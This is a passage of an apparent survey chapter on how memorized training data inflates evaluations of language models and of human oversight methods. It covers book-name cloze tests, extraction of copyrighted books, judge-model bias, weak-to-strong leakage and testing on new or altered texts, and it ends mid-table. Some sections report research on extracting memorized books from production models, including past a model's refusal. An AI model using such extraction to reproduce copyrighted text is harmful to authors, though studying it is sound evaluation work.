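In one of their items, taken from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator is about to interview a man she knows nothing about. She looks through her questions while "inwardly cursing" someone "for not providing me with a brief biography." A reader can infer that this person probably helped prepare the interview, but nothing in the passage reveals the name. GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate."

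Kate is a common name, so one correct answer could be luck. Chang and colleagues used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Always guessing "Mary," the most frequent name, would have been right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers took the test using only the passages and scored 0%.

The next table gives some of the results for GPT-4 and for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

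| | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 57% | 30% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% |
| Average for novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Average for science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Average for bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
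| Average for Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Average for novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-4 did best on books with many copies or excerpts online. For novels from before 1928, its score on a book correlated strongly (0.74) with the number of Google results for phrases from that book. For later novels the correlation was weaker (0.37). Educated raters may know a prize-winning novel well even if the model has memorized almost none of it, so experimenters can't use a book's fame to measure what a model has memorized.

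A model may score high without remembering the exact passage, by recognizing the book from its style or setting and then naming the main character. This probably helps with *Alice*. The distinction matters little for an evaluation, because a model that can identify the novel can also draw on what it knows about the plot. Low scores are harder to interpret because, like high perplexity, they can come from a model that knows a book only through summaries.

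When the models got a name wrong, they were more likely to give one from a book they had memorized than one from a book they hadn't, so memorizing famous books affected their answers about others. In a summary of an unfamiliar novel, a wrong name of this kind would be an invented detail, and a rater who hadn't read the novel could easily miss it.

### Answering without the source

Researchers can also withhold the source and count the questions the model still answers correctly, as in the blind baselines of the debate experiments. This comes closest to measuring what matters for an evaluation, which is whether the model could have done the task without reading the source. But as with those baselines, a high score can come from clues or general knowledge rather than memory of the source.

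A model with a low score can also have memorized text that it recalls only when shown part of it. In the tests, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, in short pieces, when given the 50 tokens before each piece, and nearly 80% when given 800 tokens. An evaluation that puts a whole chapter in the prompt gives the model far more text than that. So a model could fail every question about *Beloved* without the text and still rely heavily on memory once it sees the chapter.

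### How much of a book models can reproduce

The same study tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Random passages from Books3 suggest that even Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most, had memorized only about 0.6% of the collection. But it had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and about 49% of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from other companies had memorized only 4% and 6% of that book.

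An average over many books is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorized of the one book in an experiment. Using a newer model doesn't necessarily help either, because among Llama models of similar size, newer versions usually memorized more of a given book than older ones.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, ran a similar study on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They obtained 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts yielded 10% of a book or less. None of the models could continue a novel that came out in July 2025,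 after their training.

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these percentages can't be used to rank the models by memory. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is an especially poor measure of its memory, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. In the study by Fu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 could summarize classics from memory, so a model that refuses to reproduce a book's text can still draw on its memory of the plot.

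Researchers disagree about whether further training can make models reproduce much more memorized text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) claims that it lets them reproduce most of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes the highest figures, 85% to 90% of a book. Those figures include any five-word match, such as "two cups on the table," while the usual minimum is about 37 words. They also combine 100 outputs for each excerpt, which makes chance matches more likely. Cooper, who worked on both of the other book studies, accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine.

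One of Cooper's objections also applies to evaluations. Each prompt contained a detailed summary about half as long as the excerpt, so the model may have gotten some of the book's wording from the summary. The paper included no control with books that the models could not have seen. Likewise, an experimenter who tests a model's memory of a novel with questions that retell the plot may mistake information the model took from the questions for something it remembered.

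### Scores on remembered and new material

A model's memory of a source matters only if it affects the results. Chang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 passages of 250 words and asking when the book was first published. Its guesses were off by an average of 0.6 years for the 10% of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the 10% it knew least. ChatGPT's average errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years.

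They also asked GPT-4 how much time passes in the story during each passage. Its answers correlated with human readers' estimates at 0.50 for the best-known tenth and 0.27 for the least-known, but the samples were small and the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the best-known and least-known fifths, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.46.

A model that recognizes a passage can recall the book's publication date, but it has to work out how much time passes in the scene, because that differs for every passage. Questions about a novel's ending or main characters are more like dating the book, and questions about the details of a scene are more like estimating the time that passes, so memory may inflate scores for summaries of whole novels more than scores for close reading. Famous novels also differ from obscure ones in age and style, so memory may not explain the whole gap in dating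 errors.

For tests in general, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) puts the reported inflation at between a few points and 20. If all models have memorized a test to a similar degree, their scores rise together and their ranking stays the same. This inflation matters less for choosing between models than for measuring oversight, because the raters' accuracy depends on how often the model is actually right.

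Comparing two oversight methods on the same contaminated test is safer than trusting either method's measured accuracy, but the comparison can still rank them wrongly. By the formula above, the method whose raters accept more answers gains more from contamination. It could score higher than the other method on a test the model remembers but lower on a new one.

Contamination sometimes changes very little, as in Meta's estimate for Natural Questions. But such findings are hard to interpret. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* points out that nobody knows how much contamination there must be before some common detection methods pick it up.

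One such method compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. A model that memorized the originals should do worse on the new wording. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending for a short description, *CleanScore* reports that models with no contamination also scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions. The rewording had made the questions harder. Without uncontaminated models for comparison, a researcher could have mistaken the whole difference for memorization.

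The method can also miss contamination. *CleanScore* deliberately leaked test questions to a model and found that a substantial part of the benefit carried over to rewordings the model had never seen, because a model that has learned the answer doesn't need the exact question. The difference between original and reworded questions can therefore be too large or too small, depending on which problem dominates.

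A test may be contaminated even if its makers keep it secret. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test deals with only one. When two outsiders applied its categories to published documents, their agreement was low, so the exact number of kinds matters less than the general warning about private tests.

All of these comparisons measure models' scores, and none had people judge a model's answers on remembered and new sources side by side. The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on human raters. If contamination raises a model's accuracy by 20 points, people who accept answers as readily as Rahman's judges would become 7 to 11 points more accurate. They would gain 1 to 2 points if contamination adds 3.

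### Judge models that know the answer

The share of correct answers confounded Lin and colleagues' comparison of questions that judge models could and could not answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *No Free Labels* by giving judge models pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong.

Finance professionals wrote 160 new questions, and another 40 came from an existing test of mathematics and reasoning. Experts decided which of the models' answers were correct, and the researchers left out the 14% without a clear verdict. They measured how well judge models agreed with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

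| Judge model | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer | Questions it could not answer, with an expert's reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

The last column shows that agreement recovered on the same hard questions once the judge models saw a correct answer, so their main problem had been not knowing that answer. This helps rule out the possibility that answers to hard questions are difficult for any judge to compare, whatever it knows.

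The gap widened when the judge model wrote its own reference answer before judging. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it couldn't. Reference answers from a stronger model can also be unreliable. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers for the 40 existing questions and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

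This makes memorization a problem when researchers validate a judge model. If they compare the model with human experts on an old test whose answers it has memorized, it will look reliable. They may then use it to grade answers to new questions, where it has less relevant knowledge and agrees with experts much less often. The results apply only to judge models, because the human experts had the reference answers. The study doesn't show how well people would judge answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves.

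### Judges that favor their own students

A judge model can also be biased by what the model under test learned from it. Developers often train a new model on a stronger model's answers, then use the stronger model as a judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that such judges tend to favor their own student models. The judge prefers features such as style, format and wording that the student learned from it, even if it doesn't remember the source or the answer.

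The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other. Suppose GPT-4o prefers the copy trained on its own answers in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers that copy in 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score averages this excess over the two judges.

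| Pair of judges | Leakage score, Mistral 7B students | Leakage score, Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large whenever Gemini was one of the judges and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. This may mean that GPT-4o and Llama rated each other's students fairly, or that they share a preference, which the score can't detect because it compares two judges. If both favor the same style of answer, they could overrate both students and the score would still be close to zero.

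The bias benefited the smallest students most, and mixing in answers from people or other models reduced it. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features such as formatting. The three large models did all the judging, so the experiment provides no evidence that human raters have the same bias. Using human raters would remove the direct link between student and judge, but the raters' prior knowledge would again be a problem.

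A judge can also be related to the model it evaluates without either having trained the other. Li and colleagues count models from the same family as related, and such models tend to share much of their training data. An older version of a model used to judge a newer one may therefore have memorized the same books and rate the same style highly.

### Knowledge that people have already written down

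Researchers also use weak models to stand in for human supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) describes training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong. If the strong model ends up more accurate than its supervisor, people might likewise be able to train models that know more than they do. To measure success, the paper takes the gap in accuracy between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, and calculates how much of it the method closes.

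"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives pretraining leakage as one reason its results may be too optimistic. The strong model's original training data probably included text about many of the tasks. Simple science questions like those in one of the tests, for example, are all over the internet. The weak supervisor's answers may only need to get the strong model to recall what people have already written. A future model might have abilities that no one has described, and those could be harder to bring out.

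Unlike ordinary contamination, this problem can occur even when neither the test questions nor their answers are in the training data. New science questions would not remove it, because the model would still have read many human explanations of the same science. The researchers expect the leakage to help more when they prompt a model than when they train it further, but they had not tested this.

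One of their techniques carries a similar risk. Before using the weak supervisor's ratings of chatbot replies, they trained the strong model on the replies themselves, without showing it which ones people preferred. This closed roughly another 10% to 20% of the gap. But people or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the strong model may have learned from them what a good reply looks like, which the weak supervisor could not have taught it.

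To test whether the method can work without this kind of leakage, the researchers used AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier, to supervise models that had originally been trained on images without labels. The models still became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, and this can't have come from remembering labels that people had written. The result is evidence about image classification with a model as supervisor, and it leaves open how well people could bring out abilities that nobody has yet described.

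## Testing on new and unpublished texts

A model can't have memorized a novel that came out after its training cutoff, or a story that its author never published. If researchers give the model such a text and ask for a summary, anything the summary gets right about the plot must come from reading the text or guessing well. But someone still has to supply ground truth, and the newer or more obscure a text is, the fewer people know it. Researchers can pay people to read it, look for people who have already read it for pleasure, or ask the author.

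All of these raters know the source, so a study of oversight also needs people who don't, as in sandwiching. OpenAI's study of book summaries included both groups.

### OpenAI's forty books

Wu and colleagues wanted to train a model on a task that people can't easily check, and they chose summarizing novels because their labelers needed over 12 hours on average just to read a book. The researchers split each book into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarized each section, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. They also compared pairs of its summaries, and the researchers trained the model to produce the kind that labelers preferred.

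Labelers compared each summary only with the text it summarized, which could be a page or two of the novel or a series of shorter summaries. Each comparison took minutes, but this method missed some errors. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand to dance. The model was given too little of the scene and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler who later worked from that summary couldn't have spotted the mistake without knowing the novel.

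The training books came from GPT-3's own training data, so the model may have memorized some of them. For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in that data. Two labelers read each book and wrote their own summaries, then scored the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries were better.

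OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), describes a summary rated 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, and its average rating was well below 6. Labelers reported that it often confused the characters and picked out unimportant events while missing the point of the story.

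The test also provides some evidence about oversight. People who had read the books rated the largest model's summaries significantly higher when it had trained on labelers' comparisons than when it had only imitated their sample summaries. The labelers who made the comparisons had not read whole books, yet their judgments apparently improved the model's summaries. The comparisons also gave the model more data, which may explain part of the improvement.

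Feedback on the later stages, where labelers worked from the model's own summaries, was less useful. Models trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as models trained on all stages, and the last model trained on all stages was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the decline, but they found that labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so feedback may have become less reliable as labelers moved further from the original text.

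Older tests could not have replaced the 40 new books. On BookSum, a collection of famous books with summaries from study guides, OpenAI's largest models beat earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. But the researchers couldn't rule out that GPT-3 had trained on the same books. They looked through the intermediate summaries and concluded that the model had mostly followed the text, but they didn't have a measurement to confirm this. On NarrativeQA, the test built on well-known books and films, GPT-3 matched or beat the best published systems on almost every measure without seeing any text or summary.

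### New books about familiar events

Wu and colleagues' main example among the 40 books is Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, which they note could not have been in GPT-3's training data. But that data surely included years of news about Obama's presidency. The model's best summary mentions the 2008 election, the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the operation against Osama bin Laden. A model could write all of that from news coverage alone, and many raters could confirm it without having read the book.

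Other details are harder to guess. The same summary reports that after the bin Laden raid, Obama wondered whether other areas of government could achieve the same unity of effort. This detail probably came from the memoir's text, so it is better evidence than the rest of the summary that the model used that text. The model's prior knowledge also didn't always appear in its summaries. Labelers complained that another of its summaries of *A Promised Land* never mentioned Obama's presidency.

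Familiar subjects may have raised the scores. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, yet the model's summaries of them ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of summarizing fiction, where a summary has to follow characters and convey what the story is about. But some of the six deal with famous people or well-known history, so the model could have filled gaps with what it learned in training. Comparing memoirs by famous people with memoirs by unknown ones would help separate the two explanations.

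New fiction can be familiar too. *Midnight Sun*, another of the 40, retells *Twilight* from a different character's point of view, so GPT-3 could have known much of the plot before the book came out. Prior knowledge can also lead to errors. The model's summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, also on the list, included characters from the original trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. A rater who knew only the trilogy might have found their presence natural.

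### Raters who see only the summary

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked only whether summaries were confusing, so they did not need to find people who had read the books. They had GPT-4 summarize 100 books published within the previous year. Four experienced proofreaders then read the summaries without the books, marked whatever confused them and wrote a question about it. For instance, one summary mentioned that "a mysterious man" introduced the hero to something called Arrivalism, and the proofreader asked who the man was.

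The proofreaders marked 353 problems in summaries that GPT-4 built up from sections, as OpenAI's model did, and 840 in summaries that it revised continuously as it worked through the book. When the proofreaders checked one another's work, they confirmed 79.7% of the marked passages as confusing.

Not having read the book helped the proofreaders with this task, because they couldn't fill such gaps from memory. But they could judge only coherence, so they would have had nothing to mark if GPT-4 had replaced a novel's ending with a clear and consistent one of its own.

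Chang, Goyal and colleagues chose new books after finding that GPT-4 could complete several of BookSum's reference summaries from their opening words. They found no summaries of their 100 books online, only reviews that avoided giving away the plot. These reviews usually still introduce the main characters and the setting, so a model trained on them could have identified the characters more clearly. That could have affected the results, because missing information about people, places and objects was the most common problem the proofreaders marked. The researchers also acknowledge that the training data of some other models they compared, such as Claude 2 and Llama 2, may have included some of the books.

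### People who have already read the book

To check whether book summaries are accurate, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, recruited 14 people who had recently read new books for pleasure. The researchers bought copies of 26 books that these readers named. Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims. Readers marked each claim as faithful to the book, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They could search the full text and had to quote evidence where possible.

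Readers marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 78% for both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral. These models are now far out of date, but their errors show why the raters needed to know the books. About half of the unfaithful claims analyzed contradicted the story only indirectly, so a reader had to combine evidence from it to reject them. Someone who hadn't read the book could have searched for a character's name and still missed the problem.

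The researchers intended to use books from 2023 or 2024, but their list includes *Flawless* from 2022 and *Sorrow and Bliss* from 2020. Of the 26 books, 18 had been out for at least six months when the models summarized them in February 2024. A book could therefore have been new to one model and familiar to another with a later training cutoff. Since newer models usually have later cutoffs, some of their lead could come from training on more of the books or more discussion of them.

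One result suggests this was a small problem, at least for GPT-4 Turbo. Kim and colleagues asked it to judge 723 claims about seven of the books without giving it any text. Its F1 score for detecting the 69 unfaithful claims was 16.7 out of 100. Calling every claim unfaithful would have scored 17.4, so the model showed no useful knowledge of the books. They did not report the same test for Claude 3 Opus, which had the biggest lead. As with *Beloved*, a model may also recall a book only when given part of the text.

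Claude 3 Opus was the best judge model when given the entire book, but its F1 score on unfaithful claims was only 58. The researchers therefore concluded that they could not yet replace the human readers.

Second opinions are hard to get when raters must already have read the book. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for only two of the 26 books. The paired readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims, but most claims were faithful, so they would often have agreed by chance. The reported kappa of 0.621 implies chance agreement of about 77%, since (0.913 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.62.

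The researchers also checked whether each reader was consistent by comparing the first and last summaries that reader judged. They found 46 pairs of claims with the same meaning, and readers had given both claims in every pair the same label. This makes careless marking unlikely, but a reader could still have misunderstood or misremembered part of the novel and made the same mistake twice.

### Pairs of true and false claims

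For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues had readers write a test, NoCha, instead of checking a model's output. It contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of which came out in 2023 or 2024. Each pair has a true and a false claim about the same event or character. In a pair about the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*, for example, a specialist works out what kind of portal a key opens in one claim and fails to in the other. A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It scores a point only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

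Scoring true and false claims in pairs exposes some answers that are right for the wrong reason. One model labeled the true claim about the key as false on the grounds that the key hadn't come from a certain wooden chest. It correctly labeled the false claim as false, but its explanation didn't include that objection, even though the claim mentioned the same chest. The correct answer evidently wasn't based on an understanding of the story.

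GPT-4o did best at the time, with 55.8% of pairs correct. Other readers of six of the books judged 152 claims, and their answers matched the key on 148 (97.4%). Since these people had read the books, their accuracy shows only that the claims have clear answers. Someone who hadn't read a book would probably depend on the model's explanations, but in a sample the researchers checked, 22% of GPT-4o's explanations for correct labels contained errors.

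Some of the readers had advance copies, so they could write claims about novels that weren't yet on sale. The researchers also included four classics so that they could publish a sample of the test, and these were probably in every model's training data. The classics had little effect on GPT-4o's score, because *The Great Gatsby*, with 15 pairs, was the only one of the four short enough for it to process. Without those 15 pairs, its score would be between 54.7% and 57.1%, depending on how many of them it got right.

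A new novel can still be set in a world that the model knows well. The six commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, such as fantasy. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the real world may help models with historical and contemporary fiction. Length doesn't explain why the models did best on historical fiction, since those novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. But readers may have written easier claims about some genres than others.

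About 30% of the pairs contain a claim that a model wrote, including some from the summaries in *FABLES*. If a false claim began as a model's mistake, similar models may be especially likely to judge it true, which would make the test harder for them than for models that make different mistakes.

### Unpublished stories and their authors

Even a newly published novel may already have reviews and advance excerpts. Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided both in *Reading Subtext* by asking nine skilled writers for unpublished short stories. The writers supplied 25 and rated summaries of their own stories that GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B had written. A small version of Llama 2 predicted the stories much less accurately than a text it had trained on. Their perplexity was between 9.2 and 21.6, compared with 1.3 for the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*.

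The writers rated the summaries from 1 to 4 on accuracy, coherence, coverage of the plot and analysis of themes. GPT-4 averaged 3.38, Claude 3.12 and Llama 2.54. The writers considered 44% of GPT-4's summaries entirely faithful to the story, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. The models had almost certainly never seen these stories, so their memory of the texts can't have hidden any errors.

As a judge, Claude gave 85% of the summaries the top score for faithfulness, while the writers gave it to 27%. Subbiah and colleagues also tried the automated version of the proofreaders' task from *BooookScore*. It gave all three models nearly the same score for coherence, although the writers found Llama's summaries clearly less coherent. Its scores also did not correlate significantly with the writers' scores. The method was designed for longer summaries, which may partly explain this. But the writers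 also knew what the summaries should have explained, while the method uses only the summary itself.

An author knows things about a story that aren't in the text. In one story, the narrator is on a mountain summit and thinks, "The cold settled into me." A model's summary stated that the narrator decided to stay there. The author counted this as an error because the line was meant to imply that the narrator died. An attentive reader might have read the line as the model did. Each story had only one rater, its author, so the ratings don't show how often a summary missed something in the text and how often it missed something only the author knew.

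Writers may also be too attached to their own stories to judge summaries of them fairly. They may resent a summary that makes a story sound dull, or enjoy one that finds unexpected depth. One writer praised a summary for analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done," while another complained that a summary "completely misses the fundamental thread." Writers marked an average of 1.2 analysis errors even in the summaries they gave the top score for analysis. The researchers suggest that the writers may have been impressed that the models could analyze a story at all.

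A second reader with no stake in the story could help measure this effect. More writers would also help. Four of the nine supplied 20 of the 25 stories, so their tastes had a large influence on the results.

### The price of informed raters

The time that raters need depends mostly on whether they already know the text.

| | Raters | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | People paid to read the book | Over 12 hours to read, over 1 hour to write a summary | Hourly wage |
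| *BooookScore* | Proofreaders who saw only the summary | 30 minutes per summary | $15 per summary |
| *FABLES* | People who had already read the book | About 11 hours for five summaries | About $200 to $250 per book |
| NoCha | People who had already read the book | 6 to 10 pairs of claims written per hour | $3 to $5 per pair |
| Subbiah and colleagues | The story's author | 5 to 10 minutes per story | $50 per story, including its use |

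Writers are by far the fastest at reviewing summaries of their own stories. Subbiah and colleagues needed 60 to 90 minutes to read one of the stories and review its summaries. But few writers have good, finished, unpublished stories that they are willing to send to AI companies. People who read new novels for pleasure are easier to find, but researchers then have to use the books these readers like, which in *FABLES* were mostly romance, fantasy and thrillers.

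Testing on new texts requires more than paying raters. Karpinska and colleagues collected all of NoCha for $3,330, but two of the researchers also spent about 160 hours each reviewing claims and discussing them with the readers. Running the models cost about $8,000 more.

### How long a new text stays new

Texts published after one model's training cutoff may not be new to later models. The 40 books from 2020 were new to GPT-3, but any model with a later cutoff may have trained on them, or on reviews and plot summaries. Repeating OpenAI's test with a current model would require 40 newer books and about 80 more readings of 12 hours each. A model that can search the web can look up the plot during the test, whatever its training cutoff.

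Researchers sometimes make a test less useful for later models by publishing their results. Wu and colleagues put summaries of their test books on a public website. Kim and colleagues released all their summaries in *FABLES*, along with the readers' verdicts on each claim. This lets others check and reuse the work, but it also gives later models thousands of labeled statements about the plots. Of the 26 books in *FABLES*, 20 also appear in NoCha. NoCha keeps its claims about new books private, but a later model could still learn from *FABLES* which statements about those 20 books are true.

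Keeping a text private is also difficult when the model runs on a company's servers. Subbiah and colleagues had to send the unpublished stories to outside companies to have them summarized. They told the writers that the companies promised not to train on the stories but might keep them for 30 to 90 days. If a company broke that promise, the researchers would probably not find out. A later test with the same stories could then overstate how well that company's models read.

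NoCha was updated with new books in response to expiry. *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the test's leaderboard page, reports that 164 pairs about 13 more books were added in November 2024 and that the stronger models were tested on them. Small updates cost less but give less precise scores. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points on 1,001 pairs and 3.9 points on 164, and both figures would be larger if a model's errors cluster in particular books. With only the new pairs, a 5-point difference between two models could easily be chance.

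Other tests draw on a larger supply of fiction. Fiction.liveBench, whose results the research group Epoch AI tracks, has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website where writers share their work. These stories are less famous than bestsellers, but that offers only partial protection because developers could collect them from the site for training.

More recently, *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested whether models can summarize a novel's plot, describe its world and estimate how much time passes in the story. None of the seven leading models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of the average book in NoCha. Contamination is less of a threat to a negative result like this one, because remembering some of the novels would usually have helped the models. Their ability to read unfamiliar novels of that length may therefore be even weaker than the test suggests.

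## Testing on altered and invented texts

Researchers who can't find enough new novels can alter old ones or invent texts. Because they choose what the text contains, they know the ground truth without finding someone who has read it. Familiar stories need to be altered or replaced because models can answer some questions about them from prior knowledge. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) reports that three leading models correctly answered 39% to 41% of multiple-choice questions about popular films from the title and year alone, compared with about 25% for guessing.

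### Renaming people and places

The smallest change is to replace names. *∞Bench* (2024), also called InfiniteBench, does this to whole novels. Annotators replace prominent names, such as those of the main characters, with unrelated ones. They do the same in the questions, answers and reference summaries, so the original ground truth still applies. If a reference summary kept the old names, even a perfect summary would lose points for wording that didn't match. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026), which tests a way of processing very long inputs, still uses 58 of these novels, with 229 questions about them.

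A model may still recognize a story from its plot after the names are changed. *Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested this with film synopses. A model proposed new names for the people and places in each synopsis while keeping family ties visible. Glenn and Iris Holland, for example, became William and Emily Thompson. GPT-4 could name the film from 84.5% of the original synopses and 57.5% of the renamed ones. When the researchers also shortened the synopses to the main events, it could still name the film from 27% of them. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may recognize more.

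GPT-4 also rated each synopsis from 1 to 10. With renamed synopses, its ratings correlated with the films' public scores at 0.68 when it recognized the film and 0.22 when it didn't, so it may have remembered some of the scores. But the public scores are for finished films, and no one can judge the acting from a synopsis, so even an excellent judge of synopses might give ratings that correlate only weakly with those scores.

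Renaming can also bias a comparison when it disguises only one of the two texts. When GPT-4 compared two synopses and recognized just one of the films, it chose that film more often than the public scores justified. The excess was 22 percentage points for original synopses, 28 for renamed ones and 40 for shortened ones. The 22-point figure comes from only 18 pairs, so the increase is uncertain, but the preference appeared in all three versions. Pairs with one recognized film also rose from 9% to 34% of all pairs, because the changes often hid only one of the films.

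Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, cite this work as evidence that renaming and summarizing largely solve the problem. They collected 600 new novels and compared models' ratings of 150 of them with the average ratings from readers on Goodreads. Their main results don't depend on renaming, because the books came out after the models' training cutoffs. For later models, they prepared a second version of the test that renames the characters and places in the book summaries. If those models recognize the summaries as often as GPT-4 recognized the shortened synopses, they will identify about a quarter of the books and may draw on readers' ratings in their training data.

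### What a drop in score means

Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, measured how much renaming lowers models' scores on six existing tests about characters in television series, films and novels. They gave the main characters names from another culture, usually replacing English names with Chinese ones, because this made it hardest for models to tell which work an excerpt came from. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after renaming. The tests use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

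| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the speakers in a TV scene | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Finding mentions of the culprit in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Summarizing TV episodes | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Linking mentions of film characters | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Judging personality in novels | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
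| Answering questions about a scene in *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |

Every score fell. Scores on the questions about *Friends*, whose answers are in the excerpt, fell by 3 to 6 points. Scores for naming the speakers fell by 29 to 46 points, but the excerpt may not contain enough information for that task. A viewer of *The Big Bang Theory* recognizes Sheldon's lines from his personality, but if Sheldon is renamed Jie Zhang, a short scene may not reveal which lines are his. The larger drop therefore reflects reliance on memory of the script and also on ordinary knowledge of the characters, which the task was meant to allow.

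Jiang and Ferraro tried to restore this knowledge by adding short character descriptions, which hardly changed the scores. The models may therefore have memorized the scenes themselves. But some descriptions were too vague to help much. For example, the one for Joey in *Friends* describes him as energetic, extroverted and casual.

The new names may also have misled the models. The paper states that replacements keep each character's gender, but its published list for *Friends* changes Monica to Bojing and Joey to Cuixia, which the same paper calls a gender swap. If the main test used that list, models had to match a woman's lines to a man's name, and part of the drop comes from contradictory clues rather than from difficulty using their memory of the show.

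### Reversing one event

After renaming, a model that recognizes the plot and a model that reads the text still give the same answers. Reversing an event separates them. Suppose researchers rewrite a familiar story like this:

*Ilsa scrubs floors for her stepmother. One night she slips out to the governor's ball in borrowed shoes and loses one on the stairs as she runs home. The governor wants his son to marry Karin, a judge's daughter, but the son carries the lost shoe from house to house. It fits Ilsa, and he marries her.*

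This story is *Cinderella* with new names and titles. In a second version, Ilsa's feet are too swollen from work to fit the shoe. It fits her stepsister Berit, and the governor's son marries Berit. The researchers then ask whom he marries: Ilsa, a servant; Berit, her stepsister; or Karin, a judge's daughter.

| How the model answers | Renamed version | Renamed, with the event reversed |
|---|---|---|
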